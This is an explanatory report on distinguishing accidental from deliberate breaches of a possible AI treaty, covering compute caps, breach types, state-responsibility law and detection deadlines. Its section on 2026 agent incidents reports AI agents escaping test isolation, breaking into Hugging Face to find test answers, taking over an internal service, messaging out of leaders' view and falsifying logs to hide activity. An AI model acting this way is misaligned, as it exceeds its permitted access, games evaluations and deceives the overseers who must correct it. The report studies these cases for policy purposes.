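# Telling accidental from deliberate breaches of an AI treaty in time to respond

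## What an AI treaty would limit, and where negotiations stand

A treaty on advanced AI would commit states to limiting the development of the most capable AI systems. No such treaty appears to be in force, but researchers have written model agreements, and the United States and China have begun official talks about AI risks, so the practical problems of a treaty can already be studied.

One of those problems is what to do when a party breaks the treaty. A breach is any act or omission that breaks a treaty obligation, whatever the reason. It is accidental if the party's government neither ordered it nor knowingly allowed it, and deliberate if the government did either, in secret or in the open. The two can look alike from outside at first, and the other parties may have to act before they know which they are facing. How much they can see depends on what the treaty measures, and drafters most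 often propose measuring computation.

### Why drafters count computation

Developers train a modern AI model by having a computer process an enormous amount of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. As a rule of thumb, the training compute of an ordinary language model is about 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of data would take about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

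Drafters measure computing work in FLOP and the hardware that does it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is hardware that matches the performance of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, so a newer chip that is twice as fast counts as two.

An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach 10²⁴, while 10,000 would reach 10²⁴ in about three days.

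A treaty would ideally limit dangerous capability, but nobody can measure that in a system that does not exist yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear. It calls for limits that take effect before training, because once a dangerous system exists, governments must control its use as well. Compute is a suitable thing to limit because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and can be physically found and counted. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on security policy, adds that data centres and their power sources are visible from outside, and that an agreement could oblige operators to produce logs of how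 they used the machines.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, and the capability that a given amount of compute can produce rises over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that held for two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving on its own, according to the same line of research. Some recent models also gain much of their ability from computation they do while answering, which a limit on training does not cover. A fixed limit therefore becomes looser every year unless the parties lower it or restrict research too.

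### A cap: the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon, so their November 2025 draft is strict. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form the first Executive Council, and other states would join over time.

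The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need the coalition's approval and are monitored, while smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper limit is below the training compute of some models that were already public when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows at what training size models become dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

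Under a separate rule, nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices, outside a monitored facility. By the arithmetic above, a cluster just within that limit could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in under three weeks, but it would take years to approach the cap.

The draft also restricts research, because what developers can achieve with a given number of FLOP changes over time. It prohibits work that advances general AI towards superintelligence and work that would undermine the means of checking compliance. In the middle band of training runs, developers may use only approved methods, and an unfamiliar algorithm would count as evidence of forbidden research. Forbidden research is much harder to define than a limit on the number of operations. Scher and colleagues say they would rather not restrict research at all, and they concede that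 the political will for the whole agreement does not yet exist. They propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

### A duty to declare

The War on the Rocks article describes a looser bargain as a reference case for thinking about verification, but does not recommend using it directly. The United States and China would both continue developing frontier AI, but each would have to declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation on the chips the treaty covers, and carry it out under monitoring. The article does not specify the amount.

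Each country's laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site when the evidence suggested non-compliance. The parties would agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

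This gives each side warning of a rival's breakthroughs without requiring either to stop development. Whether that is worth the intrusion depends on what the parties believe about the race. If both expect development to continue and think a small lead will not last, warning spares them costly emergency efforts to catch up. But a state that believes it is about to gain a lasting and decisive advantage has little reason to announce it, and the article accepts that the bargain then fails.

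A state breaches a cap as soon as a training run passes the limit, and neither notice nor an apology makes the run lawful. Under a duty to declare, the breach is failing to declare a run or declaring it falsely; the same run would have been permitted if the state had announced it beforehand and opened it to monitors. An undeclared run may therefore be routine work with a missing form, whereas a run over a cap is what the treaty exists to prevent, however innocent the cause. The table applies both kinds of treaty to three invented runs and assumes, for comparison, that the declaration treaty also sets its threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP.

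| Size of run | MIRI draft | Declaration treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Free | Free |
| 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Lawful only with approval and monitoring | Free |
| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Lawful if declared in advance and monitored |

The treaties would also be breached at different times. If a laboratory secretly started the largest of these runs, it would violate a duty of advance declaration on the first day, but would violate a bare cap only when the run passed 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the way through. The MIRI draft's approval rule narrows that gap, because the unapproved run would be in breach by 10²² FLOP at the latest, 0.2% of the way through. A run that starts small and grows is harder to handle under either treaty, because on its first day there may be nothing to declare or forbid.

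Either treaty needs both monitoring and verification, which are easy to confuse. Monitoring is collecting information about what a party does, and verification is judging from that information whether the party is complying. The War on the Rocks article gives an example from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could monitor the ground, but they could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Moscow had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Each number reflected how much remaining doubt a government would accept, rather than a finding from seismology. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

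For AI, removing doubt may require revealing more secrets. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the workload. The same information would show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites serve its military. Engineers may find ways to prove compliance without revealing those secrets, but the article treats the idea that this can work against a hostile state as conjecture.

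### The talks as of December 2026

Neither a cap nor a declaration treaty is close. After his September summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up its AI work to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The first remark rules out a cap for now. The second complicates even a declaration treaty, which cannot work unless each side discloses something. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, judged an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

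The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's state visit that month, they made the dialogue formal and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing writes "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". A Taiwanese news report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, later gave 27 November as the confirmed date. It is unclear whether the delegations met that day and, if they did, what they agreed. The dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits,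 which sets no limit on anyone's AI development and which a government could fail to meet only by not attending.

The incident channel has more potential to create obligations. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the two sides announced it without giving a starting date or specifying which incidents would justify its use and what information each side would share. Without such rules, either government can leave the channel unused without committing a breach. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted the November round to settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it does not. Silence after a serious incident would then be a breach, much as an undeclared run would be under a declaration treaty.

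Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the dialogue, said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is a limit on conduct, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Without an agreed text, there are no precise terms for judging a suspected breach.

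In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September, the parties making promises are companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page accord calls for internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board-level committee at each company, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no enforceable federal requirement. On 3 December officials and companies added dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists: an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by that January date. A company that misses one of these dates breaks a promise to the White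 House. The administration has considered giving the accord legal force, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported, but that would make it American regulation, and a violation would give China no treaty claim against the United States.

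## Kinds of breach, from honest mistake to secret programme

A training run that exceeds a treaty's limit uses the same electricity whether a clerk miscounted the chips or a general ordered the run. Other parties would want to treat those two cases very differently, and there are several kinds of breach between them. The table defines eight kinds in all. Its examples are fictional and assume the MIRI draft's limits of 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run and 16 H100-equivalents for an unmonitored cluster.

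| Kind | What happens | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed reading | A government sincerely reads the rule one way and other parties read it another way | A laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and later trains it further with 4 × 10²³. Its government counts two approved runs; a rival counts one run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Accidental |
| Measurement or accounting error | A party understands the rule and gets a number wrong | An operator lists 12 new chips as 12 H100-equivalents. Each is twice as fast as an H100, so the true figure is 24 | Accidental |
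| Inability to control companies | A government tries to enforce the limit but lacks the staff, money or legal power | A regulator without engineers cannot check a cloud company's logs, and the company exceeds the cap | Accidental |
| Negligence | A government could have prevented the breach with ordinary care | An automatic warning about an oversized run sits unread in a ministry for a month | Accidental |
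| Wilful blindness | Officials suspect a breach and avoid finding out | A minister hears of an unregistered cluster and cancels the inspection that would confirm it | Deliberate |
| Deliberate test | A government orders a small breach to see how others react | A government approves a run of 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP and waits for complaints | Deliberate |
| Secret programme | A government orders a breach and hides it | An army trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in an undeclared data centre | Deliberate |
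| Open defiance | A government breaks the rule publicly while remaining a party | A president announces a run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Deliberate |

The last column depends on whether the government believed it was breaking the treaty. A breach that results from a disputed reading therefore counts as accidental even if a minister signed the order, as long as he believed the run was lawful. If the government privately thinks its reading is wrong and is using the ambiguity as cover, the breach is deliberate.

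Outsiders may find sincerity hard to judge. In *On Compliance*, the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) describe how the Reagan administration tested parts of a space-based missile defence although the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty prohibited tests of ABM "components". A Pentagon legal unit reviewed every test against internal rules. It usually concluded that the item could not work as a component, because of power limits or other design features that outsiders could not necessarily observe. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted the same argument from Moscow. Similarly, a laboratory that stayed under a compute cap by slowing its chips in software might well be compliant but have no way to show it.

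Even rich countries can breach a treaty because they are unable to comply. UN inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, two states with presumably some of the world's best export controls. Poorer countries have more trouble, though. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully met the requirement to report their annual consumption. A group of experts concluded that most of the others could not do so without technical help. Under a treaty that requires states to declare training runs, some missing declarations would probably have the same cause, especially in the early years, while governments were still building their chip registers.

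Negligence and wilful blindness can leave the same record of a warning that nobody acted on. The difference is whether officials suspected what an inquiry would find. Wilful blindness belongs with the deliberate breaches, even though the government does not strictly know of the breach, because officials who cancel an inspection to avoid finding out have chosen to let a likely breach continue. If it counted as accidental, a government could cheat safely by keeping its ministers uninformed.

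States have deliberately tested the limits of arms control agreements before. The ABM Treaty required certain radars to stand on the periphery of a party's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, where it was debatable whether they complied, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes report speculation by some observers that American silence over the earlier sites contributed to that decision. The United States also tested limits, putting opaque shelters over missile silos during modification work despite a pledge in the 1972 SALT I agreement not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. A later agreement banned such shelters.

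A state that leaves a treaty under its withdrawal clause does not breach it, however much its departure damages the treaty. A state is in open defiance when it remains a party and openly breaks the rules.

A breach can also change from accidental to deliberate while it is under way. If a company exceeds the cap without its government's knowledge, the breach is accidental at first. It becomes deliberate once the government knows about the run, can stop it and lets it continue. A government that knows about the run but cannot stop it has not allowed it, though it would have to explain why it did not ask for help.

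### The engineer, the company and the government

Suppose an engineer who is behind schedule alters a log to make a run that exceeded the cap look like two smaller ones. Her company may know nothing about it, and the false log may have deceived her government's inspectors even if they are competent. The breach is then deliberate for the engineer but accidental for the company and the government. In a secret programme, the reverse can be true. The engineers may believe that their run is approved, while the ministry that told them so knows that it is not.

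Whether a breach was intentional needs a separate answer for the engineer, the company and the government. An engineer's intent bears on whether to prosecute or dismiss her, and a company's on whether its regulator should fine it or take away its licence. Other states mainly want to know whether they can still rely on the government's promises. The engineer's or company's intent doesn't settle that, because either may have acted dishonestly under an honest government or honestly under a dishonest one.

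Only the government's answer determines the class in the table, because only states are parties to the treaty. The other two answers still affect what the government can do about the breach. If a company made a mistake, the government can correct it with a letter. But a company that deceived its regulator may do so again, so the government may have to seize records or shut down a site before it can promise other states that the run has stopped.

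One part of a government may not know what another is doing. A military research office might hide a project from the foreign ministry that negotiated the treaty, and diplomats who denied the project would then believe what they were saying. In this report, a breach is deliberate if the people with authority over the matter ordered it or knowingly allowed it, though in some states it may be unclear who those people are.

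### What the law makes of intent

International lawyers usually start with the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. According to the commentary, unless the obligation itself has a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention". Genocide is an exception because the Genocide Convention defines it by the intent to destroy a group.

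A clerk's miscount and a general's order to exceed the limit can both breach a compute cap that applies regardless of intent, provided the conduct is attributable to the state. Intent matters mainly when the other parties decide how to respond.

Attribution is simplest for state bodies. What an army, a ministry or a regulator does in its official capacity is the state's own conduct, and under Article 7 this holds even if officials exceeded their authority or disobeyed orders. The Commission cites the case of two Mexican officers who tried to extort money from a French national named Caire, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible, even if the officers had acted outside their competence. Spain's government gave a reason for such a rule in 1898, saying that in most cases there would be no practical way to prove whether an agent had acted on orders. A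 state could not escape responsibility for an illegal training run by blaming a rogue colonel. It would be fully responsible in law even if the government knew nothing of the run and the breach was therefore accidental.

Private companies do much of the work on frontier AI, and their conduct is not normally attributed to the state. Under Article 8 it is attributed if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, so general influence is not enough. A government would meet this test if it secretly asked a laboratory to exceed the cap, but not if it merely licensed, taxed and publicly praised the laboratory.

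Drafters can give states a duty concerning private conduct, so that a state that fails in this duty is itself in breach. International law has long held states responsible for such failures. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters because it knew, or must have known, that they were there and did not warn other states. The court did not have to find that Albania had laid them.

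The drafters can choose how strict to make this duty. If each party promised that no run above 10²⁴ FLOP would take place on its territory, one rogue laboratory would put the state in breach, however hard its regulator had tried to prevent it. Each party could instead promise to take all reasonable steps to prevent such runs, which lawyers call a duty of due diligence. The same run would then put the state in breach only if its efforts had fallen short. The Commission sets no general rule or presumption in favour of either standard, so which one applies depends on the obligation in question.

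For a treaty that depends on quick action, the strict promise seems better. Monitors would only have to establish that the run took place and how large it was. Under a due-diligence duty, they would also have to assess a foreign regulator's work before anyone could say whether there had been a breach, and that could take longer than the run. But under the strict promise, careful governments will sometimes be in breach through no fault of their own. They might accept this if the first response to a breach implied no blame.

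The law also recognises a few excuses, including force majeure. Article 23 (UN General Assembly, 2001) covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. A flood that destroyed a data centre's logging equipment could excuse a failure to hand over the logs. The excuse lasts only while the impossibility does, so the duty would return once the operator had replaced the equipment. A state cannot use the excuse if its own conduct contributed to the situation or if it had accepted the risk.

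A developer's loss of control over an AI system would rarely qualify as an excuse. After the incidents of 2026 a government could hardly call such an event unforeseen, and losing control of a system does not in itself make it impossible to comply with a limit on training. The complaining state must normally prove that the other state is responsible for a breach, but a state that claims an excuse must prove the excuse. The International Law Commission observes that often only that state knows all the relevant facts, as would be the case if it held the only copies of a laboratory's logs.

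Under Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a material breach gives the other parties grounds to end or suspend a treaty, though it does not end the treaty automatically. The convention defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If a treaty has only two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. If it has more, the others may do so by unanimous agreement, either between themselves and the offender or among all parties.

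This definition does not mention intent either. If a careless company carried out a run at 50 times the cap, a state that had promised there would be no such runs could be in material breach. A government that deliberately filed one routine form a week late would probably not be in material breach. The seriousness of a breach is independent of the intent behind it, so a government that assumes every serious breach is deliberate will misjudge some of them.

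### How often states break treaties on purpose

If nearly all breaches were accidental, governments could safely respond gently while they investigated. Chayes and Chayes give the best-known argument that most are. They argue that treaty violations are seldom deliberate and usually result from ambiguous wording, states' limited capacity to carry out their promises, and the time it takes to bring an economy or a bureaucracy into line with a new rule. They cite a survey of 200 years of American foreign relations in which the political scientist Robert Keohane identified only 40 theoretically interesting cases where an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

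Governments might comply with treaties by default for several reasons. Reassessing whether every promise is still worthwhile takes effort, so officials tend to follow the established rule unless something important has changed. States also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and they generally accept that treaties bind them. On this view, breaches mostly call for clearer rules, technical help and discussion, with sanctions playing a small part.

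Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can establish the general level of compliance empirically. They present the tendency to comply as a background assumption useful to people who want to improve treaties. It would be a mistake to turn that assumption into a probability that a particular breach was innocent.

The main reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They accept that states generally comply with treaties, but dispute that this shows states would comply with more demanding ones. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%. She hears about equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign,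 and may mostly choose ones that require little of them.

Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Either could gain in the short run by cheating while the other complied, but the threat that the other would then abandon the agreement for a time deters them. As the agreed cuts become larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With the model's illustrative numbers, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%.

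Several cases fit the argument. The SALT I agreement mostly froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers at its existing level, and its successor allowed nuclear arsenals to grow by 50% to 70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals that people associate with the Montreal Protocol came before it was ratified. Commitments in world trade did deepen, and governments strengthened the penalties as well.

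Their main example of deliberate cheating is the Washington Naval Treaty, which the leading naval powers signed in 1922 to limit their fleets. Downs and colleagues call it the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser Atago and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons each, though the treaty permitted only 33,000. Vague wording does not explain a false announcement of a ship's size, though some of the treaty's terms, such as "naval base", were vague. According to a historian they cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

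The evidence from Downs and colleagues also has gaps. The treaties that cut nuclear and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War were deep but had little enforcement, which counts against their thesis. They discount these cases because the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have built without a treaty. That is reasonable, but it leaves few deep arms control agreements to test the claim on.

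The two positions are compatible. Chayes and Chayes may be right that most treaty breaches are innocent, and Downs and colleagues may be right that the proportion falls as a treaty becomes more demanding. The MIRI draft AI treaty would be extremely demanding, because it would require the leading developers to give up the work their businesses depend on. A breach of its cap is therefore more likely to be deliberate than the general record of treaties would suggest.

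A duty to declare large training runs is less demanding, and more of its breaches would probably come from missing forms and weak regulators. But that could change quickly if a state came to expect a decisive lead. A treaty that had been easy to keep for years would then become very hard to keep just when a breach mattered most, and a long record of innocent mistakes would be a poor guide to whether the latest breach was innocent.

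### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) reached outside systems without authorisation. No treaty covered these incidents, so none was a breach, but they are useful for testing the definitions because they involved serious intrusions that no human had ordered.

The best-documented case involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had disabled some safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they reached it and broke into Hugging Face's systems between the 11th and the 13th. OpenAI's technical report describes these actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were searching Hugging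 Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass.

The attack had precursors inside OpenAI. The table gives the dates from its technical report.

| Event | Start | Who noticed, and when | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents gain forbidden internet access during training | By 26 May | An internal OpenAI team, around 26 May | OpenAI described it in its report of 26 August |
| Agents take over an internal software service | 26 June | OpenAI responders, in part on 27 June and more fully on 5 July | OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July |
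| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI saw suspicious activity on 19 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

Hugging Face knew about the intrusion within five days of its start, but OpenAI took nine days to connect it with its own agents, and by then the attack had been over for a week. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. If someone had asked OpenAI's leaders on 17 July whether their company was responsible, they could have sincerely said no and been wrong. A government, with less direct access to the facts, could make the same mistake when answering a treaty partner.

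A treaty body might therefore detect a breach long before it knows who was responsible, and the responsible party might not know either.

The break-in was not deliberate on the part of OpenAI or its staff, but negligence is harder to rule out. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to agents in a hacking test that were using an internal service in unauthorised ways, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents' activity overloaded the service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, added protections and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

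What the company "knew" is also unclear. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages in May, and responders saw it again in June. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware of the message board and of what the communication meant. Similarly, if a junior inspector saw a breach and no minister did, it would be hard to say whether the government had knowingly allowed it. A treaty could reduce this uncertainty by having each party designate an office and treating anything reported to that office as known to the government.

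If a treaty had prohibited such intrusions, OpenAI's conduct would have counted as that of the United States only if the US government had instructed, directed or controlled the operation, because OpenAI is a private company and was running its own test. If the treaty had obliged states to prevent intrusions from their territory, the United States could still have been in breach, either because an intrusion happened at all or because the government had not taken enough care to prevent it, depending on the treaty's wording. In either case the breach would have been accidental unless the government knew of the activity and let it continue.

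Another incident came closer to a dispute between states. VOA reports that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. When a foreign company's system enters a government's computers, that government may find it difficult to tell a stray test from espionage. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution suggested to VOA that governments divide AI incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during research and deliberate attacks that use AI. At first, neither the victim nor the company's home government may know which group a case belongs to. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents.

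Asking about the agents' own intent does not help much. They acted purposefully, seeking answers to a test and taking steps to get them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes those steps as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it explored what it could do. The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. No person had decided to cheat, though investigators would normally infer that from a falsified log.

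The law of state responsibility concerns the people around the AI agent, because an act of a state, according to the International Law Commission, must involve an action or omission by a human being or a group. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, investigators would therefore need to ask who chose the task, who disabled the safeguards, who read the alert and who let the run continue. The same questions apply to a government's own laboratory, except that the laboratory's conduct would count as the state's from the start.

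Governments could exploit the absence of a human order. An intelligence service might give an agent a broad goal, remove its restrictions, avoid asking how it proceeded, and later say truthfully that nobody had told it to break into anything. Under the definitions used here, this would be wilful blindness, and therefore deliberate, if officials suspected what the agent was likely to do, though their suspicion would be very hard to prove. Spain's argument of 1898 applies here too, so a state that runs such an agent should be responsible for what the agent does, whether or not anyone can prove an order.

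## How fast detection has to be

The other parties can stop a breach only if they notice it while there is still time to act. Detection time runs from the start of the breach until another party or the treaty body has credible evidence of it. Experts then have to assess the evidence, governments have to decide what to do, and the action they choose has to take effect. These later steps make up the response time. A treaty can prevent the harm only if

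detection time + time to assess + time to decide + time to act < time from the start of the breach to irreversible harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret programme needs 12 months to build an AI system that nobody could recall or contain. Monitors find the programme after five months, experts take one month to confirm the finding, governments argue for two, and the shutdown takes one. The total is nine months, with three to spare. If faster computers cut the programme's time to eight months, the same nine-month process would end a month too late.

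The longest detection time the parties can allow is the time to harm minus the response time. In the example, this is eight months at first and four after the programme speeds up. If the response time is longer than the time to harm, better monitoring can't give the parties enough time, because even instant detection would be too late.

With periodic inspections, detection time depends on when the breach starts. If inspectors come every six months and never miss anything, a government that plans a breach can start it the day after they leave and go undetected for nearly six months. An accidental breach could start on any day, so it would go undetected for three months on average. Designers still have to plan for six months, because an accident can also happen just after an inspection.

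Establishing intent can lengthen the assessment and therefore the total response time. Monitors might need days to establish that a training run exceeded the limit and months to establish why. If the parties may act only after proving intent, the whole inquiry has to fit within the time they have to respond. If they can halt the run first, most of the inquiry can happen afterwards.

Since nobody knows in advance when harm would occur, designers often use breakout time instead. This is the time a party would need to get from what the treaty permits to the capability the treaty is meant to prevent. It is a cautious substitute in one way, because a state must acquire a capability before it can do harm with it. But a party can prepare lawfully by hiring staff, collecting data and testing its code on small runs, so part of the breakout time may already be gone when it commits a breach.

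### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its standard agreement with members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty calls for the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, but defines neither term. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) reports that an advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers in 1977 and described them as provisional guidelines.

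A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The figures in the table come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
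|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in pure, unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The closer a material is to being usable in a weapon, the sooner inspectors need to notice that some is missing. Metal needs only shaping, while irradiated fuel needs chemical processing first and low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment.

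The IAEA derives these times from a pessimistic case. The agency assumes that the state already has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon, and has planned the diversion to avoid discovery. Inspectors can therefore decide how often to visit without guessing a government's intentions. They can visit less often where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. In the 2022 edition, the IAEA keeps the same quantities and conversion times but describes plans drawn up for each state, based partly on its technical capabilities. An AI treaty could similarly require closer monitoring of a party with 100,000 chips than of one with 1,000.

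Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, accepts the estimate that metal can be made into bomb parts in 7–10 days. He calculates from the shipping dates of the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb that Los Alamos made the last of the bomb's uranium parts in nine days or less. But he is puzzled that the detection goal for the same material is a month. A state that started just after an inspection could finish the parts by the tenth day, and an agency that met its goal might not notice until the thirtieth.

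A ten-day goal would still be too slow. Under the IAEA's rule, detection time should roughly match conversion time, so detection alone may use up nearly all the available time and leave almost none for the response. Cochran points out that the weapon parts would be ready before the agency's staff could prepare a report for its board and the board could report to the UN Security Council. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required. The goals may still deter a government that fears exposure, but for the most dangerous materials they do not give diplomats time to stop it.

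Inspectors can gain time by looking for an earlier step. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of a crude plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Construction would take four to six months, and the plant would produce its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week after it started operating. Inspectors who spot the building site therefore have months to respond, instead of the days they would have if they waited for evidence of plutonium.

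### The year that negotiators sought from Iran

The 2015 negotiations with Iran aimed to lengthen its breakout time, the right side of the inequality. On 2 April the negotiators announced a framework that Pichon (2015), in *Nuclear talks with Iran*, described as an "agreement for an agreement", since they still had to settle the technical details. The White House's summary, *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The framework would extend it to at least a year, for at least ten years.

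In this case, breakout time meant the time Iran would need to acquire enough fissile material for one weapon. It did not include the time needed to build the weapon, so a usable weapon would have taken longer.

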